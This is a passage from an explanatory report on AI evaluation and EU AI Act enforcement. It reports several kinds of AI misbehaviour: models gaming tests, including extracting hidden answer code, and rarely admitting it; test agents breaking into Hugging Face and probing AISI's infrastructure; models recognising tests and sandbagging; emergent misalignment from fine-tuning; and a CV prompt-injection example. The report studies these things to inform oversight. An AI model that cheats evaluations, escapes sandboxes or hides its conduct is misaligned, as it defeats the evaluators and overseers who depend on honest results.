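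Hong and colleagues ran their uplift trial from June to August 2025. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

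Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five people in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applying that interval to the internet group's 6.6% gives a success rate with models of between 1.6% and 17%. The result is compatible with models reducing the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times as high.

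When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1. The interval includes even that effect. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, by the researchers' calculation. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the models of 2025 gave beginners no help.

The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, against 55% of the other group, although this difference could be due to chance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that an average effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. They added this analysis after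 seeing how few people had finished, and it covers single tasks, whereas an attacker would have to complete the whole sequence.

The trial also shows why question sets can mislead. The models often gave wrong advice on one of the tasks, and beginners may lack the knowledge to notice. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot tell which is right. Benchmarks may overstate how much models help beginners, or the participants, who had four hours of training in using models, may have elicited the models' abilities poorly.

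The result does not transfer easily to other settings. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. On the other hand, the models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### One model with three time horizons

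In June 2026, the research non-profit METR (2026) tried to measure the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains the method. The model attempts more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

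GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. It exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
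|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

None of the three rules for scoring cheating is satisfactory. Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those tasks out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 30% figure is too low if the model could have solved any of the four honestly, and the 70% figure is too high unless it could have solved all four. Leaving the tasks out reduces the evidence, and in METR's case it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

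METR does not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

The cheating is clearer evidence about propensity. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that AISI published in July. All five cheated without being prompted to, in between 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and AISI attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. The true rates may be higher, because the language model AISI used to find the cheating may have missed some. Asking the models afterwards was not a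 reliable way to detect cheating, since they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Results on AISI's cyber ranges can change quickly from one model to the next. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Neither this range nor another, Cooling Tower, has active defenders. Zero Energy, which AISI reported on in December 2026, simulates a better-protected network, and its designers did not deliberately add a way in.

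| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
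| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. This is not strong evidence of improvement by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. When there are only a few runs, counting steps gives more information than counting completions. For example, Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones but completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview.

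Chance cannot explain the results on Zero Energy, because a model that completes 12 of 12 runs has a true success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI had spent five months building the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The five hours in that headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, an attacker with the same access could afford many attempts.

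AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. This is a fair description of the models' ability, which bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve. But the models could do worse against a real company. A setup error placed them further inside the network than AISI had intended, and AISI had switched off one of the usual protections for technical reasons. The range had automated defences but no security team, and AISI had the models' own safeguards disabled. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it thought the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

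### Tests that reached real systems

Agent tasks are more informative when the model has realistic tools, including internet access, but with those tools it can also do real damage during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder says they were looking for the solution to a benchmark, but METR, which investigated the attack and reported in August, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

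AISI had a smaller incident of its own during the cheating study. It had set up one task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. A model working on it used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks the attempt might have succeeded against weaker security. Checking that every task can be solved is therefore a safety measure as well as good test design.

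Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off. Testing offline protects outsiders but is less realistic, because real attackers can let a model look things up. A model that fails offline might succeed online, so failing an offline test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

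### When a model recognises a test

A test of propensity assumes that the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. If it can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than usual. Let b be the rate of misbehaviour when the model takes the situation for real, t the rate when it recognises a test, and q the share of tests it recognises. The tester then observes

observed rate = (1 − q) × b + q × t

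If a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those, the tester will observe a rate of 1%. Running more tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise, but no closer to 5%.

A model that recognizes it is being tested could also deliberately do badly on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores are more trustworthy in this respect, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats.

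METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment, but did not estimate how much this changed the results. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to hide it.

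This reasoning is plausible, but it means a good result in a propensity test could be either reassuring or worrying. To tell which, an assessor needs evidence from outside the test. METR points to OpenAI's monitoring of the models it uses internally, and to its practice of not training models on their visible reasoning, since that training might teach them to conceal their intentions. Reading the reasoning is not sufficient, though, because AISI found that models did not reliably mention their cheating in it. METR concludes that tests before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

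### What the Code requires of testers

The Code's requirements for the full assessment before release are more detailed than most of its rules on risk. Lighter tests during development do not have to meet those requirements.

- **Rigour:** the result has to be accurate for the test setting (internal validity), informative about behaviour outside it (external validity) and reproducible by others.
- **Staff:** the team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A relevant PhD, a widely used test method of one's own or three years of work in the field are examples of suitable qualifications.
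- **Time:** at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Access:** testers get what the method requires, which may include the model's internal workings, its visible reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Resources:** the budget has to cover long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find software faults or refusals that lower the scores.

Some of the year's results would not have met the first requirement. Zero Energy's setup error weakens its internal validity, and the lack of a security team weakens its external validity. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol lacks internal validity because the scoring rule determined the result.

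The period of 20 business days suits automated tests better than trials with people. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent 39 working days in the laboratory, not counting recruitment and analysis. A provider planning an uplift trial on this scale would have to start long before release, probably with an earlier version of the model.

### Common standards for evaluations

When Paskov and colleagues wrote their paper in 2024, the AI Act already required providers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but no standards existed for doing it well. The paper proposed four criteria: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. A test is portable if different organisations can run it on their own equipment without much extra work.

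Paskov and colleagues also warned that rigid standards could do harm because testing methods quickly become outdated. They proposed that a taskforce of independent researchers, attached to one of the expert bodies created by the AI Act, keep the standards up to date. AISI's experience supports the warning. By May 2026 its suite of shorter hacking tasks could barely measure the best models, and its hardest cyber range had stayed useful for only one round of testing.

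The Code of July 2025 requires the first three criteria by name and gives examples of how to meet them, such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and describing how the test differs from real conditions. It does not name portability as a criterion, although it encourages companies to share test methods and mentions public tools as one way to make results reproducible. Free software for running the same test in different places, such as AISI's Inspect, already existed in 2024.

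The Code's standards cover how to test but let each provider choose its tests. Two providers could follow the Code and still report results that nobody can compare, because one used capture-the-flag exercises and the other used a simulated network. A few common tests, replaced regularly like Hobbhahn and colleagues' benchmarks, would make results comparable, and each provider could still add tests suited to its own model.

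### Who chooses the tests

As with the benchmarks for classifying models, a provider can gain from a low score, and here it also chooses the tests. This can affect the result even if the provider is honest. A team under pressure to launch has little reason to spend another month improving the tools for a test the model has just failed.

The Code requires independent external evaluators as well as the provider's own team. The external evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or in their management. They also need expertise in the risk, adequate security, and the same kind of access, time and resources as the internal testers. The provider may not store or analyse their inputs to the model or its outputs without their permission.

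The requirement has two exceptions. One covers models that are at least as safe as a reference model. The other applies if the provider cannot find anyone suitable, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level, so providers may need the second exception quite often.

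METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows both the value and the limits of external evaluation. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without safeguards, access to its reasoning, and information about internal incidents. METR used this access to publish unflattering findings, including the record rate of cheating. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says these staff did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any based on confidential information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

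AISI is in a stronger position because it is a public body that designs its own tests, but it too relies on developers for access to models before release. External evaluators can therefore correct a provider's choice of tests more easily than they can limit its control over what they see and publish. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself.

The Code gives outside researchers more freedom once a model is on the market. The provider must give an adequate number of them free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as at least as safe as a reference model. The provider may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

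## Informing downstream providers and reassessing after release

A model gets a definite use when a downstream provider builds a product on it. A company that builds a CV-screening product knows what the product is for, but it did not train the underlying language model, so it depends on the model's provider for much of the information it needs.

### What the model's provider has to pass on

Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider of a general-purpose model must keep information ready for companies that intend to build on it. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, this information has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents:

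- the tasks the provider intends the model to perform, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and the methods of distribution
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the provider selected them

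This list does not include test results. The model's provider has to record them in the documentation described in Annex XI, but only the authorities can demand to see that documentation. A downstream provider could reasonably argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without knowing its error rates. The model's provider could reply that the results are trade secrets, which Article 53 protects. For open-source models exempt from this duty, a downstream provider may get no documentation at all.

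The Code of Practice turns the legal lists into a form that marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories also agree to give downstream providers any further information they need on request, normally within 14 days. The CV provider could use this to ask how often the model misreads German text. The leading developers publish many test results anyway, but they choose which ones to publish.

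### What the CV provider can reuse

Some facts about the model hold in any product. Others depend on the applicants, the instructions and the software around the model.

| Question | What the model's provider can supply | What the CV provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Does a 10-page CV fit into one request? | Maximum input size | Reuse the answer |
| Does the licence allow recruitment? | Licence and use policy | Reuse the answer |
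| Does the model read German well? | Benchmark scores, if published | Use them to choose a model, then test it on German applications |
| Does it obey instructions hidden in white text? | Results of its own attacks, if published | Repeat the test with files uploaded to the product |
| Does it reject qualified women more often than men? | General bias scores, if published | Measure rejection rates on its own applications |
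| Has it seen the test CVs in training? | Only the type and origin of the data | Write new test CVs, because it cannot find out |
| What did the provider reward in training? | Usually a general description | Accept the uncertainty and test behaviour |

Repeating the fairness test takes a lot of data. Among the CV product's 2,000 qualified applicants, the five-point gap between men and women has a 95% interval of about ±2.3 points, so it exceeds the two-point limit even after allowing for chance. Showing that the product meets the limit is harder. If it treated men and women equally and wrongly rejected 6% of each, the provider would need about 1,100 qualified applicants of each sex to get an interval as narrow as ±2 points. People would have to check that each applicant was qualified, and the provider would have to repeat the test on them whenever it moved to a new version of the model.

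General test scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform in a specific application, even when the task sounds the same. Mock and colleagues point out that a model which summarises ordinary texts well may do badly on legal documents or tenders, where a person would need special knowledge to recognise what matters. In their example, software that extracts information from job applications has to treat applicants fairly, keep their data confidential and never invent a certificate. Improving one of these can make another worse, so they suggest weighting the measurements according to the risks of the specific use. The software's provider can base these weights on the harm each kind of error would do.

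### Who tests what

Suppose the language model's provider publishes a good score on BBQ, the bias test, and advises customers to test their own products. The CV provider concludes from the score that the model is fair, while the model's provider assumes that its customers will check for discrimination. Both can cite a document in support, but neither has compared how the finished product treats men and women.

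Mock and colleagues propose that the model's provider check basic properties, and that the application's developer define the task and the permitted inputs, set measurable targets, and test the finished application against them. They argue that only the developer's test can establish trustworthiness, because the same function can carry very different risks in different applications. For example, software that recognises people could switch on a porch light or help to run a driverless train. Their argument, like Khlaaf's similar one, is sound for fairness and accuracy but not for the risk that a model gives instructions for making a poison.

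Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, add a way to find out which party caused a fault. The downstream provider runs the same tests on the original model and its adapted version, then compares the results. If the original already rates women lower, the fault lies with its provider. If only the adapted version does so, the downstream provider's data or instructions are the more likely cause. The comparison is possible only while the original model remains available, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models. The comparison also does not clearly identify the cause when a slight bias in the model becomes serious only in combination with the product's instructions.

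Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes four roles: the model's provider, the company that fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular purpose), the company that builds it into a system, and the organisation that uses the system. He would divide duties among them according to who controls the source of a risk, who can foresee it, who profits and who has the means to act. Some duties are easy to assign this way. For example, only the employer can ensure that a recruiter reviews rejected job applications, and only the model's provider can change what went into the original training.

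The principles are less clear when a CV contains instructions hidden in white text. The model's provider can train the model to ignore such instructions, but the CV provider can foresee the trick and remove invisible text before the model reads it. Both providers profit from the product. A written agreement on who tests for each hazard, and on which version, would be more useful here than the principles. Teichmann recommends standard contract clauses for passing on information and cooperating on repairs, and these could include the agreement on testing.

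Teichmann's account of the law also shows how easily the gap can arise. He writes that Article 53 requires providers to reduce risks before release and to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", but the article contains neither duty. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce only systemic risks. A CV provider that relied on his reading would expect the model's provider to have done work that the law does not require.

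An employer can also give a model a high-risk use without a downstream company. According to Hacker and Holweg, a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if somebody checks the result by hand. It would then have to run the same tests as the CV company, with less expertise and no access to the model. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines would place some of this burden on the chatbot's provider, unless it consistently excludes such uses.

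### What stays unassessed until 2027 and 2028

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amended Act postpones the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. So for the 16 months from August 2026, the Commission can fine the language model's provider for incomplete documentation, but the Act does not yet require the CV provider to test the product used on applicants.

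Discrimination and data protection law still apply to the CV product. But a discrimination claim usually starts with a complaint, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated anyone else. A careful company will test anyway, because its customers could be liable. The postponement matters most for companies that would test only if they had to.

Some products may remain exempt for longer. Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A CV product launched in 2026 could therefore remain in use after December 2027 without the required risk assessment. For many such products, the question will arise whether replacing the language model counts as a significant change.

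### When a customer changes the model

The CV provider might fine-tune the model on past applications instead of just giving it instructions. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its documentation duties then cover only the modification.

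A third of the 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used for the invented model is about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Hardly any customer would reach that figure, because the model has 100 billion parameters and would have to be trained on about 6 trillion more tokens, two-fifths as much text as in the original training run.

Far smaller changes can have large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the model answered coding requests with code that contained a security flaw, without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set that they had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The effect disappeared when the training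 examples contained secure code, or when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a lesson on security.

If each example had 500 tokens, the same fine-tuning of the invented model would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about two million times less than the Commission's threshold. The experiment used unusually bad data, so it does not show that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to have this result. But it does show that a modification can't be assumed harmless just because it used little compute. Checking for this kind of misbehavior can also take little compute. If a model misbehaves on 6% of suitable questions, asking 50 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

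In their comments on the draft guidelines, which already contained the one-third test, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the test and adding a short review of what could go wrong. A company that let a model search ordinary corporate files would normally pass this review, but one that connected it to a nuclear regulator's files might not. If the review found a major risk, the company would become a provider, however little compute it had used. The review would cover someone who fine-tuned a chatbot on hate speech, whom the compute test misses. It might not have caught the effect that Betley and colleagues found, because a reviewer who saw flawed code in the training data would expect the model to write more flawed code, not to become hostile towards people.

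### Measuring the change in behaviour

Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes measuring what the modification did. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, would compare the four ADeLe ability levels before and after:

d = Σ |level before − level after|

Suppose the original model scores 5.0 for attention, 4.5 for language, 4.4 for learning and 4.2 for reasoning. Fine-tuning raises reasoning to 4.8 and lowers language to 4.3, so the total change is d = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The modified model would count as new if d exceeded some threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single change because successive changes in the same direction add up. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

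A measure called CAPA compares the answers of two versions of a model question by question and corrects for agreement by chance. The following example uses a simplified form of it. If both versions get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, two unrelated models with those scores would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65% of the questions. If the two versions actually give the same answer to 90% of them, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. CAPA can reveal narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions are used.

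Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability levels because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. That is a good reason when deciding whether a modified model is still general-purpose, but a weaker one when assessing risk, because a model can become hostile while its abilities hardly change, leaving d close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that propensities can change while capabilities stay the same, but leave measuring this to future work. The sum also treats a loss of ability like a gain, so a company that compressed a model to run on a phone might legally have created a new one.

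Measuring a model's behaviour takes more work than counting compute. The researchers therefore suggest experiments on the most common methods of modification, to see whether simple figures such as the amount of data can predict how much a model's behaviour will change. They know of no technique that lets a provider guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will alter a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. This means a downstream provider that fine-tunes a model has to test the result.

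### What usage data show

After release, a provider that runs its own model can replace some guesses about use with data. It can use language models to sort conversations into categories without staff having to read them. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues applied this method to consumer accounts, whose users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. About 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while programming accounted for 4.2% and mathematical calculation for about 3%.

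Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 found that Claude is used very differently. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations in its consumer app and nearly half of the traffic from companies using its API. The two studies define their categories differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference in use between two general-purpose models with similar abilities.

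Neither pattern matches the usual tests. Programming is one of the four benchmarks in the capability score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, so with equal weights it counts for 25%, about six times its share of ChatGPT messages. Mathematics is one of the five scenarios in HELM Capabilities, so it counts for 20%. These tests are meant to compare abilities rather than represent use, but buyers often treat them as a guide to everyday quality. The quality of practical advice would be more relevant to ChatGPT's consumers, but it is harder to score.

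Providers can also correct a risk estimate with usage data. In the earlier example, expected harm averaged about 0.02 units per use when screening applicants made up 1% of the language model's use. If logs showed that this share had grown to 4%, the average would rise to about 0.05, and the provider would have reason to look more closely at recruitment.

The share of messages in each category is a poor measure of rare misuse. If one in a million ChatGPT messages contained a certain kind of dangerous request, a usage study would barely detect it, even though users would be sending 18,000 such messages a week. The published figures also omit most usage in other companies' products. The ChatGPT study covers only consumer accounts, and nobody has complete logs for a model that people run on their own computers.

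### Monitoring and incident reports

The Code of Practice requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep gathering evidence after release. They can use feedback from users, rewards for people who report faults, public forums and, where privacy allows, their own logs. For high-risk systems, the Act will require the product's provider to monitor as well. Teichmann notes that organisations using such a system will have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months and stop using it if it poses a risk.

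Mock and colleagues want developers to plan tests to run after release, because models learn from past data while the world changes. For example, if applicants start writing their CVs with language models, a screener that rewards fluent writing may no longer distinguish between applicants. Outside services that a product calls, such as search tools, can also change without notice.

The CV product shows how difficult this monitoring can be. Normally, nobody interviews the people it rejects, so nobody learns which of them were qualified. Of its 9,820 rejections in a year, 120 are mistakes. If recruiters reviewed 500 rejections at random, they would find about six qualified applicants, far too few to compare men with women. The provider would do better to rerun a fixed test set regularly and supplement it with recent applications that people have assessed without seeing the software's output.

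Under the Code, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report a serious incident to the authorities within a set number of days of learning that its model may be involved. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These deadlines suit sudden events that somebody notices. Discrimination in hiring may also seriously harm fundamental rights, but each of the 72 qualified women whom the product rejected sees only her own rejection. There may be no incident to report until someone compares the rates.

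An incident is one of several triggers for reassessing a model with systemic risk. Under the Code, the provider must also update its Model Report if the model gains new abilities or tools, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if new research casts doubt on the original tests. It must normally update the report for its most capable model at least every six months. The CV provider needs its own triggers, such as a new version of the language model, a new country or a new type of job.

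Some of these triggers depend on information from other companies. If a rival finds in testing that the language model marks down applicants with career breaks, the CV provider would want to know at once. Article 53 requires the model's provider to keep its documentation up to date, but does not explicitly require it to alert existing customers. Teichmann's proposed contract clauses would require such warnings. He also wants providers of models with systemic risk to track the models' most significant downstream uses, so that they can warn the companies concerned, much as a manufacturer does in a product recall.

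## How the European Commission checks an assessment

The provider of a general-purpose model writes its own risk scenarios, chooses most of its own tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Act doesn't require approval before release, but the AI Office can check the provider's work at any time. Since 2 August 2026 it has had legal powers to do so, ranging from demanding documents to taking a model off the market.

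### Dialogue and requests for information

Before using any formal power, the AI Office usually holds what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with a provider about how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The Commission describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and keeps its powers for cases where talking is not enough. The talks had already shown a weakness by March, before those powers took effect. Larger providers had hesitated to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming, according to an AI Office official cited by the news service MLex (Bertuzzi, 2026).

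Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check whether a provider meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. In the ransomware example, the Office could ask why the provider assumed 200 attempts a year rather than 1,000. It would get the provider's reasons but no independent figure to compare with the 200.

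### Testing the model itself

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a warning from the scientific panel can also trigger an evaluation. Article 90 calls this warning a qualified alert, and the panel's rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority to issue one. Before an evaluation, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

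The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify what access it wants, how and by when, and the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include:

- use of the model through an API
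- the model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The provider may not impose restrictions that would seriously hamper the evaluation, and the Commission can set a minimum connection speed. Speed matters because some tests of agents need very long, repeated runs. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's tests, as far as is necessary for a sound and confidential evaluation. This would help keep the test questions secret, so that the provider could not train its next model on them.

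The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can find them through an open call or a public tender, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, and any contracts with model providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically rule an expert out. Excluding experts because of them would shrink an already small pool, because organisations such as METR gained much of their experience by testing models under agreements with the developers.

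### Required measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this part of the procedure to EU competition law. The provider in the ransomware example might commit to giving only vetted security firms access to the model's full hacking abilities. If it broke that commitment, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

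In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. He also gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model. Mondaq gives 3% or €15 million for ignoring a request, which matches Article 101's single maximum for all the breaches it lists.

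To fine a provider, the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It first sends the provider its preliminary findings and the documents they mention, with any business secrets removed. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence. The Commission can normally impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended. Each formal step in the investigation, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

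### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation on 26 August. The 29th was a Saturday, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which probably explains the confusion.

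The Commission told AFP that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them. Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

- **Safety:** how providers protect their models, arrange independent evaluations and monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* adds that the Office also wanted to know what access outside evaluators get and what providers do with their safety recommendations.
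- **Training data:** how providers comply with copyright law, and a detailed summary of the content they used for training. These requests went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

Mondaq says more than 30 companies received the training-data request, whereas AFP and Borak give that figure for all the requests together. Either way, most recipients probably got only the training-data request. Mätzler says only the few providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Commission has not said how many companies got these questions.

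The letters Mätzler describes were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but the provider of a general-purpose model must answer a request under Article 91. The training-data requests were an easy place to start because the Office can check for itself whether a company has published a summary. If a provider is already required to publish one, failing to do so is a clear breach, but it is weak evidence about whether the model is safe.

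### The escaped test agents

The Commission's most serious case so far concerns models that attacked real organisations during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

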